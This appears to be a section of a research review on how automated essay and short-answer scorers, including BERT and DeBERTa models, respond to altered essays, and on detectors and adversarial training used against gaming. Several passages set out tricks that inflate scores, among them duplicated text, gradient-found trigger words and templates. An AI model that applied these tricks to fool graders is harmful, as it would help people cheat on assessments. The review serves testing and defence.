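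The effect of the ornate but empty paragraph suggests that fluency and length don't fully explain DeBERTa's scores. Adding the 26-word paragraph lowered scores by 0.05 points on average. If it had raised them at the same rate per word as duplicated text, a 400-word essay would have gained about 0.06 points. The gap is small, but it could mean that the model also responds to whether added text suits the rest of the essay.

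Scrambling an essay's words and then duplicating the scrambled text could show how fluency and length combine in DeBERTa's scoring. If they affect the score separately, the second copy should add nearly a point, as it does for a normal essay. If length raises the score only when the text is readable, the second copy should add almost nothing.

### Dividing the score among the words

Attribution methods calculate how much each word contributed to an essay's score, without altering the essay. Parekh, Singla and colleagues applied one such method, integrated gradients, to SkipFlow and the memory network in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020). In a later paper, Singla and colleagues, largely the same team, added their own BERT-based scorer. The two papers share many experiments, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

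A neural scorer represents each word by a list of numbers. The method starts from a blank essay, in which all these numbers are zero, and increases them in small steps until they reach their values in the real essay. At each step it measures how much the score would change if one word's numbers changed slightly. The sum of these effects is the word's credit:

creditᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

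Here F is the scorer, x is the essay, b is the blank essay, and α runs from 0 (the blank essay) to 1 (the real essay). The word credits add up to the essay's score minus the blank essay's score.

Suppose a tiny scorer gives two points for the word "evidence" and one more if "because" also appears. Its formula is F = 2x₁ + x₁x₂, where x₁ = 1 if "evidence" is present and x₂ = 1 if "because" is present. An essay with both words scores 3. Integrated gradients splits the extra point equally between the two words, giving "evidence" a credit of 2.5 and "because" a credit of 0.5. These credits add up to the score, but they don't show that "because" is worth nothing on its own.

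### Scores that depend on a few words

The credits for ASAP question 2, which asks whether libraries should remove offensive books, would surprise a teacher. The memory network gave the most credit to words such as "to", "of" and "are", while "shelves" and "libraries" counted against the essay. In the example that Parekh and colleagues print, SkipFlow gave hardly any credit to words after the first 30 percent of the essay. In Singla and colleagues' BERT-based scorer, most of the credit went to markers that the software adds at the start and end of a text.

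In a transformer such as BERT, a marker can collect information from every word in the text, so the scorer may have used the words even if the marker receives high credit.

Parekh and colleagues then deleted the words with the least credit. On question 7, scored from 0 to 30, they removed 60 percent of the words from each essay. SkipFlow lowered 63 percent of the scores, by an average of 7.4 percent of the range. The memory network lowered nearly 95 percent of them, by 8 percent of the range, or 2.4 points. Across their essays, SkipFlow needed an average of 31 percent of the words to stay within one point of its original score, and the memory network needed 51 percent. Staying within one point is easy on questions 3 and 4, where it is a third of the range, but much harder on question 7.

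These deletions are also a worst case, because the team used the scorer's own calculations to choose words that mattered little to the score. Deleting the same number of words at random changes the scores more. Singla and colleagues describe the remaining text as ungrammatical, but some of it still makes sense. Their example with 40 percent of the words removed includes the clumsy but understandable sentence "A time that I was patient was last year at cheer competition."

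Shuffling is better evidence that these scorers ignore context. When Parekh and colleagues shuffled all the words in an essay, SkipFlow's scores changed by about 7 percent and the memory network's by about 1 percent. Singla and colleagues report similarly small changes for their BERT-based scorer, and conclude that all three treat an essay as a bag of words, a collection in which order doesn't matter. This would put the three closest to the vocabulary-only scorer in the table of predictions. DeBERTa's scores, by contrast, fell by 42 percent of the score range after the same kind of change.

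Their experiments with trigger words support the same conclusion. The software that finds these words starts with a meaningless phrase such as "the the the" and repeatedly replaces its words with others that should move the score further, according to the scorer's gradients. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's scores for every essay on question 5, by half of the score range on average. Three extra words would have barely changed the scores if SkipFlow only counted words.

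These words have some connection to the scores. Question 5 asks about the mood of a memoir, so good answers may well mention friendship and gratitude. But the scorer gives too much credit for the words alone, without a sentence that connects them to the memoir. Many of the triggers occurred mainly in essays with a particular score. On question 4, for example, the misspelling "conclution" was typical of answers that scored 0.

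The effect also varied much more across questions than Singla and colleagues' summary suggests. They write that three words can move the scores of about 99 percent of essays, but in their detailed results for SkipFlow, three-word triggers raised 100 percent of the scores on question 4, 68 percent on question 1 and 43 percent on question 8. Answers to question 4 are the shortest in the collection and essays on question 8 are the longest, so three words make up a much larger share of the text on question 4.

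### False facts and rare words

Attribution also shows which words in an alteration a scorer credits. When Parekh and colleagues put a false statement at the start of an essay, about 70 percent of its words ranked in the top fifth of the essay's words by credit. When the same statement came at the end, only 30 percent did. In the example stating that the world is flat, SkipFlow raised the score from 24 to 25 out of 30, and the memory network left it at 18.

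Their results for nonsense essays differ from what Perelman found with e-rater. In 15 essays from the BABEL program, rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered the memory network's scores, while common ones such as "celebration" raised them. Parekh and colleagues take this as evidence against the common belief that scorers favour obscure vocabulary, but it is evidence only about their own models. E-rater measured the length and rarity of words directly, whereas a neural scorer has to learn the value of each word from essays, and students rarely use words like "legerdemain".

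### Changing one property at a time

Wang and colleagues argue that integrated gradients cannot show whether a scorer uses grammar or cohesion, because it divides credit among single words and those properties depend on how words combine. They also object that the alterations in earlier tests changed several properties of an essay at once.

Each edit to an essay targets one of three properties: accuracy, complexity of language, or organization. These were chosen after a comparison of five scoring guides for English tests, all of which mention them. When GPT-4 corrected the errors in an essay, for example, the density of errors fell sharply, while measures of vocabulary and sentence structure stayed almost the same.

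Correcting errors without changing the ideas or their order raised the DeBERTa model's scores by 0.99 points on the TOEFL essays and 1.06 on ELLIPSE, on a scale from 1 to 5. Shuffling the sentences, which damages the order of ideas, barely changed the scores. The correction result supports the local fluency explanation for DeBERTa, using a much more natural change than scrambling. Human raters might also raise a learner's score by a point if the errors disappeared, so the result doesn't show that the scorer gives accuracy too much weight.

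The same experiments contradict the claim that BERT-based scorers ignore word order. Swapping words within sentences lowered the team's BERT model's scores for the TOEFL essays by 1.26 points, nearly a third of the score range. Singla and colleagues had found a change of about 3 percent after shuffling.

Training could explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 9,900 TOEFL essays, whereas the ASAP collection has fewer than 2,000 responses to each question. Word order also varies more among English learners than among American high school students, so a scorer is more likely to learn it from the TOEFL essays. Singla and colleagues report that fine-tuning made no significant difference to their own BERT-based scorer, so the training method alone is less likely to explain the conflict.

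RoBERTa, another transformer, lowered its scores for the TOEFL essays by 0.19 points when the team shuffled sentences within paragraphs, but by only 0.02 when they shuffled sentences across the whole essay, even though the second change disrupts the order of ideas more. Something other than coherence, perhaps a difference in formatting, probably caused the larger drop.

A model fitted to human scores can remain somewhat sensitive to organization, though much less than to errors. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on between 50 and 800 ELLIPSE essays. With 100 essays, its QWK rose from 0.40 to 0.63. Four of the five fine-tuned versions still scored shuffled essays lower, by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points on average.

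### Comparing what human and machine scores go with

Other studies leave essays unaltered and measure which features correlate with high scores from people and from machines. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) compares the marks of human examiners with the combined marks of several language models. Of 33 linguistic features, 20 correlated reliably with the machine marks and five with the human marks. In a regression, surface features explained 38.5 percent of the variation in the machine marks and 11.1 percent in the human marks.

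Part of this gap could come from random error, which weakens every correlation. A combined mark contains less random error than one person's mark, but each model's marks alone still gave figures between 32 and 36.5 percent, so combining them explains little of the gap. Random error in the human marks could explain more. The pattern also varied by university. The machine marks had the stronger correlation for 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but only 14 at Nottingham.

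*Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, compares a Qwen model with human raters on 505 English essays by Chinese high school students. Their overall scores were highly consistent, but the model gave more weight to grammar, sophisticated words and complex sentences, and in its scoring good vocabulary could make up for errors. The human raters tolerated minor errors and gave more weight to content and visual presentation. Most tests don't treat visual presentation as part of writing ability, so an automated scorer isn't always wrong when it differs from human raters.

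The difference nearly disappears in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), which studied several scoring models for a French language test. The models followed the linguistic features only slightly more closely than the human raters did. For instance, the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure correlated at 0.52 with the proficiency level. Surface features may be more valid evidence in a language test than in a university assignment, where the mark also depends on knowledge of the subject.

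None of these correlations shows what caused a score. Altering the essay can show it, and so can intervening inside the scorer.

### Reading scores from inside a model

Huang and colleagues examined the internal workings of 25 language models while the models scored responses to BESTEP, the Taiwanese test of academic English. The models have between 0.13 and 10.3 billion parameters. They are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or score essays.

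Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes a text. The team recorded these activations just before the model wrote its score. They fitted a regression, called a probe, to predict the human score from the activations, and tested it on responses that weren't used to fit it. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would be no better than guessing the average score.

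| Task | Average words | Average R² at the best layer | Models clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 47 | 0.43 | 9 of 25 |
| Emails giving an opinion | 117 | 0.63 | 22 of 25 |
| Essays | 214 | 0.77 | 25 of 25 |

To test whether the probe's result was due to chance, the team shuffled the human scores 1,000 times and refitted the probe each time. This check can't rule out essay length as an explanation. If longer essays got higher human scores, a probe could predict those scores from activations that only reflect how much text the model has processed. Comparing the probe with a prediction from word count alone would show how much information the activations add.

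A probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. R² typically fell by about a third between the best layer and the last one, and in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task, the last layer's activations predicted the human score worse than guessing the average every time. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that activations distinguish good essays from bad ones, including across different essay questions. Activations are therefore useful for building a scorer, but this finding doesn't show what a model's own score depends on.

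### Steering the score

To find out what the models use, Huang and colleagues changed the activations directly, which is called steering. They started with the responses that an LLM had made worse on one criterion and that trained raters had checked. For grammar, they subtracted the average activations for the versions with bad grammar from the average for the originals. The difference is a direction that should move the activations from bad grammar toward good grammar. They made similar directions for vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, and two kinds of relevance.

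They then added a direction to the model's activations while it scored a damaged response, and recorded how much the expected score changed. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the expected score is 4.1.

If a model judged each criterion separately, the grammar direction should raise the score of a response with bad grammar much more than the vocabulary direction does. The directions differed in the two longer tasks, so a model could have used them separately. Five of the six raised scores by 0.17 to 0.36 points when the team applied them to responses with the matching fault. But the matching direction raised scores by an average of only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or about 2 percent of the effect.

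Each direction is based on only five to twelve pairs of responses, so imprecision could have hidden a larger advantage. Among the quarter of cases with the most reliable directions, the advantage rose to 8.3 percent, which is still small. Removing the part that two directions had in common before comparing them did not give the matching one a clear advantage either.

If adding grammatical errors lowers an essay's score, the model still may not judge grammar separately. It may respond to several kinds of damage through one general signal. Such a model could still give a reasonable holistic score, but its separate scores for grammar and organization would be harder to trust, because a fault in either could lower the score for the other.

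This resembles the halo effect in human ratings, which a model could have learned from text written by people. Huang and colleagues could not test this because their 75 responses had only holistic human scores. The models were also weak scorers, with a median correlation of 0.41 with the human scores. Further training might help them separate the criteria.

### Do unusual inputs say anything about ordinary essays?

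Most of the alterations produce texts unlike any in the scorer's training data. No student hands in an essay with all its words in random order, for example, and a network's output for such a text may be arbitrary. The results for scrambled or duplicated essays could therefore be accurate and still not show how the scorer treats normal writing.

One reply is that students can submit unusual texts. Ravindran and Choi call duplication, memorized paragraphs and added high-scoring words highly plausible in real tests. In a pilot study by Singla and colleagues, 20 college graduates and three testing experts tried to fool a testing company's scorer with repetition, nonsense, invented words, a second language and parts of the question. The team had shown them its own tests and paid them, so the study shows what people can do when they try, but not how often students do it.

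This reply settles the question for anyone who wants to know what a trick would gain. If duplication adds a point, the student keeps the point whether or not the text resembles the training data. The reply is weaker for trigger words, because finding them requires access to the scorer's internals, though any student could copy them once they are published.

The reply does not show that length also drives the scores of ordinary essays, but two details of the duplication results make that more likely. First, the shifts varied little from essay to essay, whereas they would probably vary more if the model reacted arbitrarily to strange input. Second, many duplicated essays are unusual only because they repeat themselves. Duplicating a 200-word essay, for example, produces a 400-word essay, which is a normal length.

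Gentler edits would provide stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues' corrected essays look like ordinary student writing, so the objection about strange text hardly applies to them. To test length, an LLM could make each essay 20 percent wordier without adding ideas, and human readers could confirm that it had added none. If the scores still rose, strange text could not explain the increase.

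## Using the tests to train and screen scorers

A developer whose scorer fails a negative test can either change the scorer, usually by training it on altered essays, or leave it alone and add a check that flags suspicious essays before their scores count.

### Training on altered essays

Adversarial training adds altered examples to the training data, each labeled with the score it should get. Kabra and colleagues tried this with five of the eight alterations from their survey, the ones on which people and scorers differed most. The training set was half original essays and half altered ones. An altered essay's target score was its original score minus the average number of points people had taken off for that alteration. For grammatical errors the average was 2 points, so an essay on question 7 that scored 20 would have a target of 18 after the software added errors to it.

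This target is crude because every altered essay loses the same number of points, even if the alteration barely harmed it. It also doesn't suit short scales. Scores on question 3, one of the four in the experiment, run from 0 to 3, so an essay that scored 1 would get a target of −1. The team doesn't mention converting the deduction to each scale.

Kabra and colleagues tested the result on the alteration used in training and on others, and describe the gains as marginal, but even these gains are hard to confirm. For the alteration used in training, the average rise became smaller and the average fall became larger, which are both improvements. But N_pos, the share of essays whose score rose, reportedly increased too, which the paper itself defines as a deterioration. Mislabeled rises and falls wouldn't explain the conflict, because with the labels swapped, the average sizes would have moved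 the wrong way. The team also doesn't report QWK on ordinary essays after the training, so any loss of accuracy would have gone unnoticed.

Liu and colleagues built the defence into their scorer, using one network to check coherence and another to check relevance to the question. They trained the coherence network on original essays with their human scores and on shuffled copies with a score of zero. For the relevance network, the zero-score examples were essays on other questions.

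When the team added off-topic essays to the test set, the full scorer had a QWK of 0.883, compared with less than 0.18 for versions without the two checks. When they added both off-topic and shuffled essays, its QWK was 0.709. More than 82 percent of the altered essays got less than a fifth of the maximum score.

All these tests used the same two alterations as the training. The off-topic essays in the training and test sets also came from the same small group of ASAP questions, so the relevance network could have learned to recognize answers about cyclists or airships without comparing an essay with its question. The relevance network needed only 3 passes through the training data, while the coherence network needed 120.

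The full scorer's accuracy on ordinary essays is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues measured its QWK of 0.773 on them without the coherence and relevance scores, because the original dataset contains no altered essays. In real use, the scorer would need both scores for every essay, since nobody knows in advance which essays were written in good faith.

Results from other teams suggest that this kind of training doesn't carry over well to material unlike the training examples. In Kabra and colleagues' tests, Liu and colleagues' scorer gave BABEL essays, which are computer-generated nonsense, an average of 92 percent of the score range. In *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection*, Das, Vadi and Yadav (2024) trained a BERT scorer for each ASAP question to give zero to essays from three other questions, then tested it on essays from the remaining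 four. The scorers caught only half of these off-topic essays on average, ranging from 93 percent for question 6 to 11 percent for question 7.

### Training a scorer to ignore harmless changes

Adversarial training can also target oversensitivity by training the scorer on altered essays that keep their original scores. In *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring*, Philip and Tashu (2024) used a language model to replace phrases in an essay's most important sentences. A second model estimated how likely each new phrase was in essays with the same score and in essays with other scores. The software kept a phrase only if it fitted the original score clearly better than any other.

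The team tested three networks on ASAP questions 2 to 5. The table shows QWK averaged over the four questions. For these results, the software replaced 30 percent of a chosen sentence and added one altered essay for every two originals.

| Network | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, altered essays in test | Altered essays in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | 0.745 | 0.628 | 0.795 |
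| Bi-GRU | 0.740 | 0.618 | 0.792 |
| DistilBERT | 0.731 | 0.630 | 0.788 |

Training on altered essays more than made up for the loss, but the test contained only the kind of alteration used in training. The last column also doesn't show that the networks became better at scoring ordinary essays, because its test set mixes originals with altered copies. The software made more copies of essays with rare scores, and a wider spread of scores can raise QWK by itself. The altered copies could also have raised QWK if some were made from essays in the training set, which the paper's description doesn't rule out.

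No human readers checked the new phrases. If some of them made an essay worse, the training taught the networks to overlook real damage.

### Tricks that the training left out

The clearest evidence on unseen tricks comes from short medical answers rather than essays. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked with ACTA, a program that marks answers as correct or incorrect. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis. ACTA compares each new answer with answers that people have already marked, and gives it the same mark as the most similar one if the two are similar enough.

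The team simulated three tricks that a student who doesn't know the diagnosis might try. In one experiment, they trained ACTA on examples of all three. In another, they trained it on two, and the third appeared only in the test. The table shows how many of the simulated answers ACTA wrongly accepted.

| Trick | No tricks in training | All three in training | Only the other two in training |
|---|---|---|---|
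| Words copied from the patient description | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| A ChatGPT summary of the description | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Correct and wrong diagnoses listed together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

ACTA's F1 on real answers stayed at about 0.98. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that ACTA accepted.

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues conclude that training a scorer on some tricks helps it resist others, but the results are mixed. Training protected against copied words only when it included them. It did help against summaries, but these weren't entirely new to the program because they use much of the same material as copied words. The improvement on mixed diagnoses is the strongest evidence that the training transfers, since neither of the other tricks lists several diagnoses.

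For tricks left out of training, combining ACTA with four language models trained on medical or scientific text lowered the rates to 4.0 percent for copied words and 2.9 percent for summaries. The rate for mixed diagnoses stayed almost the same, at 6.8 percent. It is unclear how much the adversarial training contributed to these results, because the paper reports the same error rates before training for every model and combination. GPT-4, which had no training on the tricks, accepted 11 percent of the copied words, 3 percent of the summaries and 1 percent of the mixed diagnoses, but these figures come from only 100 answers per trick. It marked 93 of 100 real answers correctly.

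Such training could also harm honest students. Three of the roughly 15,800 simulated answers exactly matched real correct answers, but the team still labelled them incorrect. Three errors make little difference among so many answers, but a scorer trained on data from a less careful simulation could learn to reject many answers that deserve credit.

### Measuring how far an essay is from normal

A detector doesn't need examples of cheating if it can recognize ordinary essays. Das and colleagues trained a BERT scorer on ordinary essays alone and recorded the numbers that each of its layers produced for them. The detector measures how far a new essay's numbers are from the average, using the Mahalanobis distance:

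D = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the new essay's list of numbers, μ is the average list for ordinary essays, and Σ describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The detector adds the distances from all layers and flags the essay if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose each essay were described by only two unrelated numbers. The first averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the second averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An essay with the values 60 and 7 is one standard deviation from the first average and four from the second, so D = 1² + 4² = 17. The second number contributes 16 of the 17, even though it is only 2 away from its average and the first is 10 away.

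On ASAP, the detector caught an average of 93 percent of the essays written for other questions, and 85 percent of the essays it flagged were off-topic. The team also added a component to keep the scorer from scoring essays too high. With it, the scorer's average QWK on ordinary essays was 0.76, slightly higher than without it. The paper doesn't say whether the 0.76 includes the zeros that wrongly flagged essays would receive.

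Das and colleagues then tried several alterations. All of them were new to the detector, since it had trained only on ordinary essays.

| Altered ASAP essays | Share caught |
|---|---|
| BABEL essays | 99.8% |
| Essays with repeated sentences | 99% |
| Essays generated by GPT-2 | 95% |
| Essays with an off-topic middle | 91% |
| Essays generated by GPT-Neo | 90% |
| Essays with added excerpts from speeches | 75% |

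These are good results for unseen alterations, but they are somewhat optimistic because of how the team chose the threshold. They set it at the point where precision and recall matter equally, which requires knowing which essays are off-topic, whereas a testing programme has to fix its threshold before it sees a new trick.

The detector also had particular trouble with essays that contained very many sentences from speeches. This is surprising, because more unrelated text should make an essay less like the normal ones.

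### Flags for nonsense, repetition and templates

E-rater flags repetitive and off-topic responses, among others, and ETS calls these flags advisories. An advisory means that the score may be unreliable, and on important tests a person usually reviews the response. In *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016) found that some flags were more consistent than others at identifying responses that e-rater and human raters would score differently.

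Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier to detect BABEL essays, using the features that e-rater already calculates. It distinguished BABEL essays from students' essays with 100 percent accuracy. They also ran it on 434,656 responses from real tests, and it flagged 76, or about one in 5,700. Human raters had given each of these either a 1 or a code meaning that it could not be scored, so the flags would have done the students little or no harm. Cahill and colleagues received a patent on the method in 2023.

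Perelman objects that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, since no student could use BABEL during a test. The detector's 100 percent accuracy is also weak evidence that it would catch other nonsense, because the training and test essays came from the same generator. Cahill and colleagues tried a more general approach that measures how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. It only partly separated the two groups, and its performance depended on the writing task.

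Repeated text is easier to find because a program can split an essay into sentences and count how many occur more than once. Half of the text in a doubled essay is repetition, and two-thirds in a tripled one. A limit of 30 percent would catch all the duplicated essays that DeBERTa scored too highly, and it would flag few honest ones because students rarely write the same sentence twice by accident. But a student could stay under the limit by repeating only one paragraph, or avoid exact matches by changing a few words in each sentence. DeBERTa would also still reward length, so other kinds of padding might still raise scores.

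The template detector that Samant and colleagues built for Pearson looks for stretches of a response that match a list of known templates or the essay question, allowing for small differences. It then decides whether to flag the response based on counts of the remaining words, which are presumably the student's own. The team preferred this to fine-tuning BERT, which tends to memorize the templates in its training data. Staff can also add a new template to the list without retraining the detector.

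In a test with 106 responses, the detector caught 32 of the 55 with significant templating, or 58 percent, and flagged none of the other 51. With so few responses, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6 percent. Some of the essays it missed used templates not on its list, and in others the human raters had been stricter about a moderate amount of copied text.

Students move to new templates after each update, so the 58 percent applies only to the templates in that sample. The detector may also have changed how students prepare. Samant and colleagues report that online videos increasingly advise students to answer the question, fill the gaps with more than single words and avoid language errors.

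### What a false alarm costs

Even if a detector looks accurate in a study, most of the students it flags in real use may be honest, because cheating is rarer there. On ASAP question 1, Das and colleagues' detector caught 95 percent of the off-topic essays, and 86 percent of its flags were correct. The test set had about 100 off-topic essays and 357 ordinary ones, so the detector wrongly flagged about 16 of the ordinary essays, or 4.5 percent.

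Suppose that only 1 percent of 10,000 essays are off-topic. The detector would catch 95 of those 100, but it would also flag about 450 of the 9,900 on-topic essays, so more than four out of five flagged students would have been flagged wrongly.

The harm depends on what the programme does with flagged essays. Das and colleagues' system gives each one a zero, so 450 honest students would lose all their points. If people read the flagged essays instead, a use Das and colleagues also mention, most of these students would get a fair score, and the programme would pay for about 545 readings rather than 10,000.

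False alarms may affect some students more than others. The detector measures how unusual an essay is rather than how bad it is, so an original approach to the question could also trigger it. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues warn that defences against gaming could unfairly penalize non-native speakers and students from underrepresented groups. A testing programme should therefore report false-alarm rates for each group as well as overall.

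Human review helps only if reviewers can tell honest essays from dishonest ones. That is easy for off-topic essays and BABEL essays, but Pearson's raters often disagreed about templates. Pearson has people check a sample of flagged responses before setting the threshold, so that the detector doesn't unfairly penalize anyone.

A scorer can also send essays to people when its confidence is low, as the engine in Texas does. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) reports that the engine performed poorly on these responses. This is a good sign for the screening, because high agreement with human scorers would have meant that people were rescoring responses the engine could handle alone.

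### Testing with alterations the developer has not seen

Once developers train a scorer on a fixed perturbation suite, a good result on that suite is weaker evidence of quality, because the scorer may have learned to recognize traces of the software that made the alterations. For example, Kabra and colleagues took all their speech excerpts from eight speeches. If the same excerpts appear in training and test essays, a network can lower the score whenever an essay contains a phrase from one of those speeches, without learning anything about relevance.

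Testers can prevent this by holding some material back from training. How much a good result proves depends on what they hold back.

| New in the final test | Example | What a pass makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Only the students' essays | The same speeches in different essays | The scorer memorized particular essays |
| The inserted text | Speeches that the training did not use | The scorer memorized the speeches |
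| The type of alteration | Training with insertions, testing with shuffled sentences | The scorer learned to spot one kind of change |
| The people inventing the tricks | Writers who know about the new defences | The defences cover only tricks the developer thought of |

Most of the training experiments changed only the essays between training and testing. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues kept a whole type of trick out of training, but tested on the same exam questions. The last row matters most in practice, because students and the people who advise them adapt to a scorer's defences.

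A final test should also include harmless and helpful changes, such as a well-chosen synonym or a corrected spelling error. If every altered essay in the training data has a lower target score, a scorer can do well by penalizing any sign of editing. It would pass every test that uses harmful changes but fail when a change improves the essay.

Held-back tests become less useful if developers look at the results, fix the weakness and run the same tests again, because the tests are then part of the development process. An outside group could keep a private set of tests, report only the overall results, and replace old alterations with new ones over time.

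Human reviewers have to find the tricks that nobody has anticipated. Reviewing only flagged essays reveals false alarms but not the cheating that the detector missed, so reviewers also need a random sample of unflagged essays. The sample has to be large if the trick is rare. If one unflagged essay in 1,000 contains a new trick, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37 percent chance of including none, and it takes about 3,000 essays to reduce that chance to 5 percent. One example may still not be enough, because raters often miss a template the first time they see it.
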